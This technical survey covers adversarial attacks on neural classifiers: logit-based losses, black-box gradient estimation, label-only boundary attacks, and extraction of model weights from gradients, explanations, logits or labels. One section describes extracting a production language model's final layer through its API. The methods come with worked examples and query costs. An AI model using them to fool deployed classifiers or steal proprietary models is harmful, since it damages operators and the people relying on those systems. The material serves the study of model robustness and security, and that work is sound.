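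These attacks succeeded on every picture in the tests on ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10 with random target labels, the mean ℓ₂ change was 0.33, with intensities scaled from 0 to 1. The advantage over earlier methods was smaller for ℓ∞, where a simple iterated version of FGSM also always succeeded, with a mean change of 0.014 against 0.013 for the new attack. For the easiest target label, iterated FGSM did slightly better, despite the paper's claim that the new attacks were never worse.

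### Why the loss uses logits

Cross-entropy is the obvious loss for an attacker because it is the one used in training, but it has a weakness. For a picture of true class y, its input gradient is

∇L = Σ pᵢ (∇zᵢ − ∇z_y), summed over the wrong classes i

Every term in the gradient contains the probability of a wrong class. When the model is very confident, all of these probabilities are tiny, so the gradient is too. This is called softmax saturation.

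Multiplying w and b in the example by 200 changes no labels, and a sign step still needs an ε of just over 0.171. But the score at x is now 120, so the probability of "dog" is about 8 × 10⁻⁵³. The usual 32-bit format can't hold a positive number smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the probability as zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy then becomes (0, 0, 0), and FGSM leaves x unchanged. The gradient of the score is (400, −200, 100), which still has the right signs.

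Carlini and Wagner found that this kind of rounding caused several older attacks to fail against defensive distillation, a defence that greatly enlarges the logits. They also found a subtler problem on ordinary networks, where the gradient of a loss built on probabilities was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original picture and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search was therefore about a million times too large by the end.

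"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" compared seven losses on 1,000 MNIST pictures with random target labels. With the tanh method, the logit loss and cross-entropy both succeeded every time, with a smaller mean ℓ₂ change for the logit loss (3.47) than for cross-entropy (4.35). A loss on the difference between two probabilities found adversarial examples for only 44% of pictures.

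*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) repeated the comparison on a small CIFAR-10 network that was not designed to hide its gradients. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on every picture with its usual logit loss, and on 88.62% when the loss used softmax outputs. The softmax rate was higher, 93.41%, for a network trained with a penalty on large weights. This fits the explanation, since smaller weights tend to give smaller logits.

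Attacks now commonly use a logit loss. Uesato and colleagues use one because logits respond more linearly to changes in the input. AutoAttack, a widely used package for testing robustness, combines four attacks, two of which are versions of PGD with different losses, according to *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022). One version uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a ratio of logit differences, which stays the same if all the logits are multiplied by 200.

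The same problem affects an attacker who sees only rounded probabilities. A sealed copy that rounds probabilities to four decimal places would report 1.0000 for the enlarged example and for every input near it, so its scores would be no more useful than labels until the attacker got close to the boundary.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker with a sealed copy that returns logits can't read the gradient directly, but can measure it by changing one feature at a time. In the original example, a query at x returns 0.6. Raising the first feature by 0.1 gives 0.8, so the slope is (0.8 − 0.6)/0.1 = 2. The same increase in the second feature gives 0.5, a slope of −1, and in the third it gives 0.65, a slope of 0.5. These slopes are the weights w, and subtracting w·x = 1.1 from 0.6 gives the bias b = −0.5. The attacker has recovered the whole model exactly with four queries. A neural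 network has different slopes at different inputs, so the same procedure gives only the gradient at x, and recovering the model takes much more work.

The *ZOO* attack (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) estimates each derivative with two queries, one slightly above and one slightly below the current value, which makes the error proportional to the square of the step rather than to the step itself. It uses these estimates to minimise a version of the Carlini-Wagner objective that has log probabilities in place of logits.

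Estimating a full gradient for Inception v3, which has 268,203 features, would take 536,406 queries. At 10 milliseconds per query, near the low end of what Chen and colleagues report for that model, this would take an hour and a half, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. Chen and colleagues instead pick 128 features at random, estimate only those derivatives and update only those features.

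The attack also reduces the number of values it has to search by choosing a 32 × 32 picture of changes and enlarging it to full size, rather than choosing a change for every pixel. If it stops making progress, it moves to finer pictures. It then concentrates on the areas where earlier changes were largest, usually around the main object. In one of their attacks, Boytsov and colleagues take the simpler approach of nudging a block of features together and dividing the change in the loss by the number of features in the block.

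An attacker can also change every feature at once, in a random direction v. The difference (f(x + hv) − f(x − hv))/2h is the slope along v, and multiplying it by v gives a crude estimate of the gradient. In the example, v = (1, 1, 1) has a slope of 1.5 and gives the estimate (1.5, 1.5, 1.5), which is wrong in every entry and has the wrong sign in the second. The directions (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1) and (1, −1, −1) give the estimates (0.5, 0.5, −0.5), (3.5, −3.5, 3.5) and (2.5, −2.5, −2.5). The average of all four estimates is (2, −1, 0.5), which equals w.

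Estimating the gradient from random directions saves no queries when the input has only three features. With 268,203 features, the attacker can stop long before the average is accurate and still have a useful direction. For n random directions in d dimensions, with n much smaller than d, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(n/d). Fifty directions give a cosine of about 0.014. Even this small cosine is useful because it is about seven times the typical value for a random guess, and the attacker can repeat the step many times.

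In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) draw the directions from a normal distribution, a technique called natural evolution strategies (NES), and feed the resulting gradient estimate into PGD. They tested the attack on Inception v3 with ε = 0.05, on pixel intensities from 0 to 1, and targeted a randomly chosen wrong label for each of 1,000 pictures. It succeeded 99.2% of the time, with a median of 11,550 queries, about 2% of the number that two-sided differences would need for one complete gradient.

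Ilyas and colleagues then assumed that the attacker sees only the top label and its score. Their attack starts from a picture that already belongs to the desired class, because that class's score would be hidden if the attack started from the original picture. It then gradually makes the picture more like the original, using NES to keep the desired class as the top label. This succeeded 93.6% of the time, with a median of 49,624 queries. They used the same approach against Google's Cloud Vision service, which returned scores for only a few top classes.

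Uesato and colleagues built a similar attack, SPSA, that uses directions made up of +1s and −1s, as in the example. They compared it with NES and ZOO and thought the choice of optimiser was relatively unimportant, although SPSA worked reliably in their tests.

### Random search

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search and doesn't estimate a gradient. It makes a random change to the input, keeps it if it reduces the true class's lead over its strongest rival, and otherwise discards it. Each attempt uses one query.

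The best ℓ∞ change to a linear model's input moves every feature by the full budget, ε, up or down, and successful changes to neural networks' inputs are usually similar. Square Attack relies on this pattern. It first adds vertical stripes, one pixel wide, whose colour values are each +ε or −ε. In each round it picks a random square and sets the change in each colour channel to +ε or −ε throughout that square. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, which in the standard version allows 10,000 rounds.

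In the small example with ε = 0.18, suppose the attacker first raises all three features and gets a score of 0.87. Lowering the first feature instead reduces the score to 0.15, so the attacker keeps that change. Lowering the second as well raises it to 0.51, so the attacker undoes that change. Lowering the third reduces the score to −0.03, and the label changes after four queries.

On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and colleagues report that their untargeted ℓ∞ attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best previous method of this kind. Some of the gain comes from the shape of the changes, because networks that process images in small patches are especially sensitive to stripes and squares. The attack also helps when gradients are available but misleading, which is why AutoAttack includes it. The paper proves convergence only for a variant, under assumptions that the ℓ∞ version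 doesn't fully meet, so the evidence for the attack comes from the experiments.

### Labels alone

A tiny change to the input rarely changes the label, so comparing labels at two nearby points usually gives the attacker no information unless the points are on opposite sides of the decision boundary. An attacker who has only labels must therefore first find a point on the boundary.

An attacker can find the decision boundary from labels alone by bisection. The attacker takes any input labelled "dog", such as (0, 1, 0), and queries the point halfway between it and x. That point is also labelled "dog", so the boundary lies in the half nearer to x. The next query, a quarter of the way from x to the original dog input, returns "cat", so the boundary lies between the two queried points. Each query halves the interval, so 20 queries locate the boundary to within a millionth of the original distance.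 Here it lies at about (0.429, 0.5, 0.286), an ℓ₂ distance of 0.287 from x.

To get closer to the original picture x, the attacker needs to know which way the boundary faces. The Boundary Attack of Brendel, Rauber and Bethge works by trial and error. It takes a small random step along the boundary and another towards x, and rejects the move if the classifier returns the original label. HopSkipJump, by Jianbo Chen, Michael Jordan and Martin Wainwright, estimates the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it. The attacker queries many random points around the boundary point, gives each direction a plus sign if the label there is "dog" and a minus sign if it is "cat", and averages them to get a direction that points roughly into the "dog" region. The attacker takes a step that way and bisects back towards x. In the example, a step of 0.3 along the true normal followed by bisection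 reduces the distance from 0.287 to 0.268, close to the minimum of 0.262.

The random directions have to be spread evenly. When every entry is +1 or −1, as in the earlier example, the first weight outweighs the other two combined, so the label depends only on the sign of the first entry. The average would then point along the first feature and miss the other two. Drawing the directions from a normal distribution avoids this.

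Near a flat boundary, an attacker can estimate the normal well from labels alone. With the same number of random directions, the cosine between the estimate and the true normal is about 80% of what scores would give, and each direction takes one query instead of two. Much of the disadvantage of using labels comes from having to find the boundary again after every move, and from boundaries that curve.

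The earlier label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues needed many more queries. It estimated a score from labels by adding random noise to the picture many times and counting how often the classifier still returned the desired label. It then ran NES on this substitute score, so each evaluation of the score took a batch of queries. On 100 ImageNet pictures with ε = 0.05, it succeeded 90% of the time, with a median of 2.7 million queries. That median reflects an early method more than any fixed number of queries an attacker must make when the scores are hidden.

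An attacker can also recover the example model from labels, except for its scale. The attacker keeps the second and third features at 0.3 and 0.4, varies the first, and finds by bisection that the label changes when the first feature is 0.3. Raising the second feature by 0.2 moves this crossing point up by 0.1, so the second weight is −0.5 times the first. Raising the third feature by 0.2 instead moves the crossing point down by 0.05, so the third weight is 0.25 times the first. The position of the boundary then gives b as −0.25 times the first weight.

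After three bisections, or about 60 queries, the attacker knows that w is a positive multiple of (1, −0.5, 0.25). The attacker can't learn the multiple from more labels, because the original model and the version enlarged 200 times label every input identically, but the attack doesn't need it. If the first weight is set to 1, the score at x is 0.3 and the absolute weights add up to 1.75, so the threshold is still 0.3/1.75, or about 0.171.

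### What a missing gradient costs

Backpropagation computes all the derivatives of one number together. In a simple network, the forward pass multiplies each layer's input by its weight matrix, and the backward pass multiplies by the same matrix transposed. Both take the same number of multiplications, so a forward pass and a complete input gradient together take about as much computation as two forward passes, however many features the picture has. In 1983, Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved more generally that computing a function and all its derivatives takes at most a small constant times as many operations as computing the function alone.

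The attacker needs the weights for this. Without them, estimating the gradient at a 224 × 224 colour picture by one-sided differences takes 150,529 queries, one for the picture itself and one for each feature. The next table compares what it takes to get one complete gradient or, for labels, one boundary normal, assuming a millisecond per run and 20 queries per bisection.

| Available output | Three-feature example | 224 × 224 colour picture | Time for the picture |
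|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1 gradient | 1 gradient | About 2 milliseconds |
| Logits, one-sided differences | 4 queries | 150,529 queries | 2.5 minutes |
| Labels, bisection for each feature | 60 queries | About 3 million queries | 50 minutes |

NES and Square Attack show that an attacker rarely needs a complete gradient, so the gap between whole attacks is smaller. A 20-step PGD attack takes about as much computing as 40 ordinary runs of the classifier, whereas the score-based NES attack took a median of 11,550. These figures come from different tests, so the ratio of nearly 300 is only a rough guide.

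The cost of those queries depends on where the model runs. Ilyas and colleagues quote a 2018 price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries from Clarifai, a company that sold image classification online. The following comparison applies that price to their own ImageNet results, ignoring a small free allowance.

| Output per query | Success rate | Median queries | Offline, at 1 millisecond each | Online, at the 2018 price |
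|---|---|---|---|---|
| All class probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 | 12 seconds | $28 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | 50 seconds | $119 |
| Top label | 90% | 2.7 million | 45 minutes | $6,480 |

If an attacker can see only the labels from an offline copy, an attack that would otherwise take a few seconds takes under an hour, even with the inefficient 2018 method. This delay would hardly deter someone who needs a single picture to fool the target, but it matters more to someone who needs many. At 45 minutes each, 10,000 adversarial pictures would take 312 days on one machine, while 20-step PGD could process the same number in under seven minutes.

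On a live service, a limit of 1,000 queries an hour would stretch the median score-based attack to about 12 hours and the label-only attack to 112 days, giving the operator far more time to notice the near-identical pictures. The attacker could spread the queries over many accounts, but that would take more work and money. The recent attacks that NIST describes often need fewer than 1,000 queries, which would fit within one hour's limit, so a rate limit alone offers little protection against them.

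## What do gradients and logits reveal about the model's structure?

Someone who holds a sealed copy of a classifier or uses it through a remote service cannot read its weights, but may be able to work them out from what it returns. Services have a reason to return more than a label. A hospital that uses a classifier to read scans, for example, may want to know which pixels led to a diagnosis. The simplest such explanation is a saliency map, which displays the input gradient as a picture.

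Although the attacks in the previous section don't need the weights, an attacker who recovers them can stop querying the target, compute every later gradient by backpropagation, and run or replace individual layers. A competitor may just want the model without paying to train it.

Most research on recovering weights concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by its own weights and adds them up with an offset. If the result is positive, the unit is active and passes the result on. Otherwise it outputs 0. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and offset while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged, and so does reordering the units in a layer. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) point out in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* that an attacker therefore cannot identify the exact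 weights from outputs alone. An attacker can at most recover a functionally equivalent model, which gives the same output as the original for every input.

### From gradients to weights

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli et al., 2018) shows how an attacker can recover a small network from its scores and input gradients. The simplest case is a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b, whose gradient is w at every input. For the three-feature score from the previous section, a single gradient gives the whole weight vector, (2, −1, 0.5), and one score then gives the offset b. If the service returns the gradient of a probability p instead, the attacker divides it by p(1 − p) to get w.

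The main result concerns a network with one hidden layer of h units:

f(x) = w₁ max(A₁·x, 0) + … + w_h max(A_h·x, 0)

Aᵢ is the vector of weights going into unit i, and wᵢ is the weight coming out of it. Each unit switches on or off where Aᵢ·x = 0, and these boundaries divide the input space into cells. Within a cell the same units stay active, so the model f is linear and its gradient is constant, equal to the sum of wᵢAᵢ over the active units. When an input crosses unit i's boundary, that unit's term is added to or removed from the sum, so the gradient changes by wᵢAᵢ or −wᵢAᵢ.

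Take two input features and two hidden units, with A₁ = (1, 0), A₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and w = (2, −1). The attacker moves along the line of inputs (s, −1), which crosses both boundaries:

| Position on the line | Active units | Score | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| s below 0 | None | 0 | (0, 0) |
| s between 0 and 4/3 | First | 2s | (2, 0) |
| s above 4/3 | Both | 1.4s + 0.8 | (1.4, −0.8) |

The attacker can find the boundaries by bisection. The gradients at s = −1 and s = 2 differ, so there is at least one boundary between them. At the midpoint, s = 0.5, the gradient is (2, 0), which differs from the gradients at both ends, so there is a boundary on each side. Further halving narrows the location of each boundary to a tiny interval. The jump in the gradient at s = 0 is (2, 0), which equals w₁A₁. The jump at s = 4/3 is (1.4, −0.8) − (2, 0) = (−0.6, −0.8), which equals w₂A₂.

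These jumps don't show which side of its boundary a unit is active on. The second jump would look the same if the unit were active where 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ is negative. To settle this, the attacker writes down a formula with both possibilities for each unit. With u = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, it is

f(x) = a₁ max(2x₁, 0) + a₂ max(u, 0) + b₁ max(−2x₁, 0) + b₂ max(−u, 0)

The attacker then queries two inputs from the same cell and their mirror images. The scores at (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 1.4 and 0.6, so 2a₁ + 0.6a₂ = 1.4 and 2a₁ + 1.4a₂ = 0.6, which gives a₁ = 1 and a₂ = −1. The scores at (−1, 0) and (−1, −1) are both 0, so b₁ and b₂ are 0. The recovered model is max(2x₁, 0) − max(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, 0). Its first unit has incoming weights (2, 0) and an outgoing weight of 1, while the original's has (1, 0) and 2. The two models still return the same score for every input.

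A finite number of answers is enough here because Milli and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network's form and number of hidden units. They also assume that the vectors A₁ to A_h are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, so the network can't have more hidden units than input features. They further assume that each Aᵢ has length 1 and that no two point in the same direction, but these assumptions don't limit the result, because rescaling or merging units produces an equivalent network that meets them.

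Under these assumptions, the method succeeds with high probability after O(h log h) queries, and it reports any failure. The number of queries grows slightly faster than the number of hidden units and does not depend on d, the number of features. No method could use far fewer queries, because a network with 3,072 features and 100 hidden units has 307,300 weights and each query returns 3,073 numbers (a score and a gradient), so the attacker needs at least 100 queries. An attacker who sees only the score gets one number per query and needs about d times as many queries. Milli and colleagues show that their method still works with scores alone if the attacker estimates each gradient by finite differences.

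### How much gradients help in practice

The proof covers one small class of networks, and according to Jagielski and colleagues, nobody had put the method into practice by 2019. For their experiments, Milli and colleagues used an approach that works with any architecture. They trained a new classifier to match the target's outputs. In half of the comparison, they also trained it to match the target's input gradients, by adding the squared distance between the two models' gradients to the loss. They measured the new classifier's accuracy on 10,000 test pictures.

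One query with a gradient was enough to copy a linear MNIST classifier, whereas outputs alone would take 784 queries. A small convolutional network, which applies the same weights to every patch of a picture, reached 95% accuracy on MNIST after 10 queries with gradients or 1,000 without. On CIFAR-10, the same architecture needed 100 queries with gradients and 10,000 without. The advantage was smaller for two larger CIFAR-10 networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, where gradients cut the queries needed to reach 75% accuracy by a factor of about ten. The theoretical saving is a factor of d, the number of input values, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10, so it is a poor guide to the saving on large networks.

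Gradients helped most when the attacker had no suitable images and had to query the model with random noise. On CIFAR-10, the copy of the convolutional network reached 50% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, but only 11% after 10,000 queries without gradients, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. The attacker's choice of architecture also mattered. Gradients still cut the number of queries tenfold when the attacker trained a VGG11 network to imitate ResNet-18, but helped very little when ResNet-18 was trained to imitate VGG11.

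Milli and colleagues found that a service gains practically no protection from the attack by processing its gradients with SmoothGrad before returning them. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at several noisy versions of the picture to produce a cleaner saliency map.

### Extraction from other explanations

In *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) compare 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, 13 of them on model extraction. They point out that a service can keep its parameters secret and still return gradients that are nearly as useful for learning the model. Their account of Milli and colleagues' work is slightly misleading because it compares gradient queries with "label queries", but the weaker query in the original proof returns the score.

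Gradient explanations also help an attacker who has no pictures like those in the training data. Such an attacker can train a generator network to produce useful queries, but normally has to estimate the target's gradients from many outputs. Miura, Shibahara and Yanai's MEGEX attack instead uses the gradients that the service returns as explanations. Oksuz and colleagues report that it reached 81.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 2.5 million queries, compared with 20 million for an attack without explanations. With 20 million queries, MEGEX reached 91.61%. Needing only 2.5 million queries could matter a great deal to someone who pays for each one. For the holder of a sealed copy that takes a millisecond per run, it would cut the querying time from about five and a half hours to 42 minutes.

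MEGEX's results on processed gradients were also less clear than those of the earlier SmoothGrad test. SmoothGrad and a related method, Integrated Gradients, helped the attack on two sets of small images but were less effective on CIFAR-10. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on how much of the useful gradient remains after processing, so a service can't judge the risk from the name of the explanation method.

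Many of the studies also change the training method or the queries when they add explanations, so it is hard to isolate the explanations' benefit. Oksuz and colleagues single out an attack by Yan and colleagues as a cleaner comparison, in which adding explanations to the predictions improved the substitute's accuracy by 1.25 percentage points on MNIST and 9.25 on CIFAR-10. These gains are much smaller than the query savings might suggest.

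A counterfactual explanation shows the user a nearby input that would have received a different decision, such as the same loan application with just enough extra income to be approved. It doesn't involve gradients, but for a linear classifier, the change from the original input to the nearest counterfactual is a multiple of the weight vector. In the three-feature example, the nearest input on the boundary is about (0.371, 0.414, 0.343). The change from x is (−0.229, 0.114, −0.057), which is w multiplied by −0.114. One such explanation therefore reveals the model up to its scale. Learning this from labels took about 60 queries in the previous section. An input just past the boundary point is also an adversarial example.

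Oksuz and colleagues describe attacks that recover decision trees and linear classifiers exactly from counterfactuals. On a standard collection of census records, another attack trained a substitute that agreed with the target on about 93% of inputs after 1,000 queries. These results are for tabular data, where each feature has its own meaning. On images, an attack that used LIME and SHAP, two common methods for scoring the importance of each feature, got too little information from the scores of single pixels.

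### From logits to weights

An attacker who sees only logits can find the same boundaries, because the logits are continuous but their slope changes where a hidden unit switches on or off. Jagielski and colleagues used this to build a working attack on networks with one hidden layer. The attack needs the logits as 64-bit numbers and has four stages.

First, the attacker looks for these changes of slope, or kinks, along a line through the input space. Bisection would take about one step for each bit of precision, so Jagielski and colleagues use a shortcut. In the two-unit example, the attacker measures a score of 1 and a slope of 2 at s = 0.5, and a score of 3.6 and a slope of 1.4 at s = 2. If there is only one kink between these points, it must be where the two straight lines meet, at s = 4/3, and the score there must be 8/3. The attacker checks this with a fifth query. If the score differs,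 there is more than one kink, and the attacker searches a smaller range.

The check can still go wrong. Between s = −1 and s = 2 there are two kinks, but the lines from the two ends meet at s = −0.571, where the predicted and real scores are both 0. The attacker would record a kink where there is none. One more query, for instance at s = 0.5, would expose the mistake, because the second line gives a score of 1.5 there, but the real score is 1.

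Second, the attacker measures how much the slope changes at the kink in each input direction. At (4/3, −1), the slope changes by −0.6 along the first feature and −0.8 along the second. These changes give the relative sizes of the unit's incoming weights, but not their signs. To compare the signs, the attacker moves along both features together. The slope then changes by −1.4, the sum of the two separate changes, so the weights have the same sign. With opposite signs, the change would have been −0.2.

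The attacker now knows that A₂ is a multiple of (0.6, 0.8) but, as with gradients, doesn't know which side of the boundary the unit is active on. In the third stage, the attacker finds an input that lies on every hidden unit's boundary, then moves in a direction that affects only one unit. In the example, this input is (0, 0), where the score is 0. Moving to (0, 1.25) changes the score to −1, while moving to (0, −1.25) leaves it at 0, so the second unit is active on the side of (0, 1.25). In the last stage, the attacker calculates the outgoing weights by ordinary least squares, since the logits are a linear function of the hidden units' outputs.

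Jagielski and colleagues trained five MNIST networks of each size and compared each extracted network's labels with the original's on 10,000 test digits. For networks with 12,500 to 50,000 parameters, all the labels matched. At 100,000 parameters, the average agreement was 99.98% after about 1.2 million queries, or roughly 12 per parameter. At a millisecond per query, a copy would answer them in 20 minutes. They also mention an extracted network of the same size, with 128 hidden units, that agreed with its original only 80% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with the average, but it fits their explanation for failures. About one estimate in 10,000 was wrong, which gave a hidden unit the wrong offset and so affected every input. Training the remaining weights to correct such errors raised that network's agreement to 99.75%.

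### Deeper networks

With one hidden layer, the attacker can choose exactly what goes into each hidden unit. In a deeper network, later units receive the outputs of earlier ones, so the attacker controls their inputs only indirectly. The attacker must also find out which layer each kink belongs to, and small errors in estimating the first layer grow in the layers after it.

In 2020, Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov extended the approach to deeper networks by treating the weights like the secret key of a cipher. In a differential attack on a cipher, the attacker encrypts pairs of slightly different messages and compares the results. Here, the attacker similarly compares the logits on either side of a kink. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2020 attack needed a manageable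 number of queries, but its computing time grew exponentially with the number of hidden units. The hard part was finding each unit's sign, which is the side of its boundary on which the unit is active.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed the exponential running time. They applied their techniques to a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million parameters. But a complete extraction is harder than its separate steps, because the attacker has to recover each layer from imperfect estimates of the layers before it. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) credit Liu and colleagues with showing, the same year, that complete extraction is feasible on trained networks when the attacker sees logits.

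Liu and colleagues also found weights that are hard to recover with this kind of attack. Suppose unit A feeds into unit B, but A is always off at the inputs where B switches. The jump at B's boundary then contains no information about the weight from A to B, although that weight may affect the output at other inputs. Such weights were more of a problem in deeper layers.

The attacks described so far can work with a single logit, but a classifier normally returns one for each class. In *Beyond Scalar Probes*, Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) use all of them. When a hidden unit switches, the gradient of every logit jumps by a multiple of the same vector. If the two-unit network had a second logit, in which the second unit's outgoing weight was 3, the gradients of the two logits would jump by (−0.6, −0.8) and (1.8, 2.4). Both jumps are multiples of A₂, so the attacker can combine them to reduce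 the effect of rounding errors without making more queries. Abad and colleagues found that this improved the recovery of weights, particularly from 32-bit outputs. Using all the logits does not solve the other problems of depth, and they say that the extra information about outgoing weights does not directly strengthen a complete extraction.

### From labels to weights

If the classifier returns only labels, an attacker can't see its slope directly, but the labels still reveal the shape of the decision boundary. In a ReLU network, the boundary is made of flat pieces and bends where a hidden unit switches on or off.

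Suppose the two-unit network returns one of three labels, depending on whether its score is below 1, between 1 and 2, or above 2. Where only the first unit is active, the score is 2x₁, so the boundary between the first and second labels is the vertical line x₁ = 0.5. This boundary bends at (0.5, −0.375), where the second unit switches on. The boundary between the second and third labels bends at (1, −0.75) for the same reason. Both bends lie on the line 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ = 0, so the attacker can use them to find the direction of A₂. With thousands of features, the attacker also has to work out which bends belong to the same unit.

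*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes its attack as the first that can in theory recover a functionally equivalent network from labels. It reports that extracting a network with 100,000 parameters takes several hours on one processor core. But finding the signs took exponential time, as it had with logits. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) proposes a faster way to find them. The attacker walks along the decision boundary in both directions from a bend and measures the distance to the next bend caused by a later layer. The distance tends to be shorter on the side where the unit is active.

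However, their experiments on trained networks did not test what a real attacker could do. According to Ito and colleagues, they used the network's internal values, which an attacker wouldn't have, to calculate the boundary's direction and detect the bends. A later version includes a complete attack that uses only labels, but on an artificial network with three hidden layers and weights chosen by hand to make the signs easier to find.

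Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, raised a more basic objection. The attacker learns about a unit only from inputs where it switches between active and inactive, but some units are active for almost every input. Finding an input where such a unit switches becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks, and missing a single unit can stop the attack or leave a lasting error. The paper proposes inferring the missing unit's weights from their effect on the next layer.

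The same three researchers then found a way to recover signs without further queries. A unit contributes its weights to the slope of the decision boundary only when it is active. They therefore compare the unit's weight vector with the boundary's direction on each side of a bend, and use statistics from many bends to decide on which side the unit is active. On an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 units, they used 50 bends for each unit and found 506 of 510 signs correctly, while the boundary-walking method found 337. They gave both methods exact weights for the earlier layers, and 50 bends is fewer than the 100 to 1,000 that boundary walking is thought to need. *Normal Alignment* (2026) presents another statistical method that avoids exponential time.

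Ito and colleagues believe they were the first to completely extract trained deep networks from labels alone. Using MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, they recovered every hidden unit except those that were never or almost never active. The networks had only 16 units in each hidden layer, yet the attack needed an enormous number of queries. The table compares their results with those of the logit attack by Jagielski and colleagues. It assumes a millisecond per query, although networks this small would run much faster.

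| Output | Hidden layers | Parameters | Queries | Time at 1 millisecond each | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit logits | 1 | About 12,500 | 150,000 | 2.5 minutes | 100% |
| 64-bit logits | 1 | About 100,000 | 1.2 million | 20 minutes | 99.98% |
| Labels | 4 | About 13,500 | 5.3 billion | 62 days | 98.5% and 100% |
| Labels | 6 | About 14,100 | 106 billion | 3.3 years | 99.7% and 99.9% |

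For networks with similar numbers of parameters, the label attack used about 35,000 times as many queries, though the extra layers account for part of the difference. The agreement figures are not comparable either, because Jagielski and colleagues tested on real digits, while Ito and colleagues tested on 100,000 images of random noise, which show less about how the copies would classify a real image. Hiding the logits therefore means an attacker needs many more queries to recover the weights, but the attacker can often craft an adversarial example from labels in a few thousand queries or fewer.

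### The width of the last hidden layer

Logits can also reveal a fact about the architecture without any search for kinks. The last layer of a classifier computes

z(x) = W h(x) + b

where h(x) is the output of the last hidden layer, W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of offsets. Suppose that the last hidden layer has 512 units and that there are 1,000 classes, as in ResNet-18 when it classifies ImageNet pictures. The attacker collects the logits for 1,001 pictures and subtracts the first set from each of the others. The offsets cancel, which leaves 1,000 vectors of the form W(h(x) − h(x₁)), each with 1,000 entries.

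The rank of a matrix is the number of its linearly independent rows. If the attacker stacks these vectors into a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, its rank can't exceed 512, because every vector is a combination of the 512 columns of W. (Without the subtraction, the offsets could raise the rank to 513.) The measured rank is therefore a lower bound on the width of the last hidden layer, and in practice it usually equals the width. The attacker doesn't need all 1,001 pictures, because 514 are enough to show that the rank stops growing at 512.

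Rounding errors obscure the result because even a tiny error makes a row independent of the others. The attacker therefore computes the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the vectors spread in each independent direction, and looks for a sharp drop after the 512th. Probabilities work as well as logits if the attacker takes their logarithms and, for each picture, subtracts the average over the classes.

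The same matrix also gives the attacker partial information about W, the weight matrix of the last layer. The columns of W span a 512-dimensional subspace of the 1,000-dimensional space of logits, and the attacker can calculate that subspace. The logits don't determine W itself, because for any invertible 512 × 512 matrix G, the weights WG and the hidden output G⁻¹h(x) produce the same logits. The method needs more classes than hidden units. A CIFAR-10 classifier returns only ten logits, so the matrix's rank can't exceed ten, whatever the width of the last hidden layer.

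Language models suit this attack because they assign a score to each of tens of thousands of possible next words or word fragments, while their hidden layers are only a few thousand units wide. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used the attack on OpenAI's commercial interface. They found that the hidden layers of two older models, Ada and Babbage, were 1,024 and 2,048 units wide, and recovered their last layers, up to the ambiguity just described, for less than $20. The interface did not return complete logits, so they reconstructed them from partial scores, using an option that let users raise the score of chosen words.

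### Recovering weights and imitating behaviour

The complete extractions described above are all of small, fully connected ReLU networks. Image classifiers in use today are usually much larger and have convolutions or other components that these attacks don't cover. The attacker also generally needs to know the number of layers and units. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) aims to remove that requirement.

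Jagielski and colleagues prove that some networks with a single hidden layer are practically impossible to extract from logits, whatever method the attacker uses. Such a network returns 0 for nearly every input and a nonzero value in one tiny region, which the attacker can find only by trying inputs. With 8-bit pixels, finding this region in a network with 30 hidden units can take about 256¹⁰ (roughly 10²⁴) queries. Networks trained on ordinary pictures are unlikely to behave this way, but a functionally equivalent copy must match the original on every input, including rare ones.

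Numerical precision may be a more practical obstacle for someone attacking a sealed camera or phone. The attack by Jagielski and colleagues fails if the classifier adds noise to its probabilities, omits some of them, or returns only labels. The label attack by Ito and colleagues assumes that the network computes precisely and that the attacker can submit any real numbers as features. A device that accepts only ordinary image files restricts each feature to 256 values, so the attacker can't use inputs far outside the normal range of intensities or take the tiny steps needed to locate a kink or bend.

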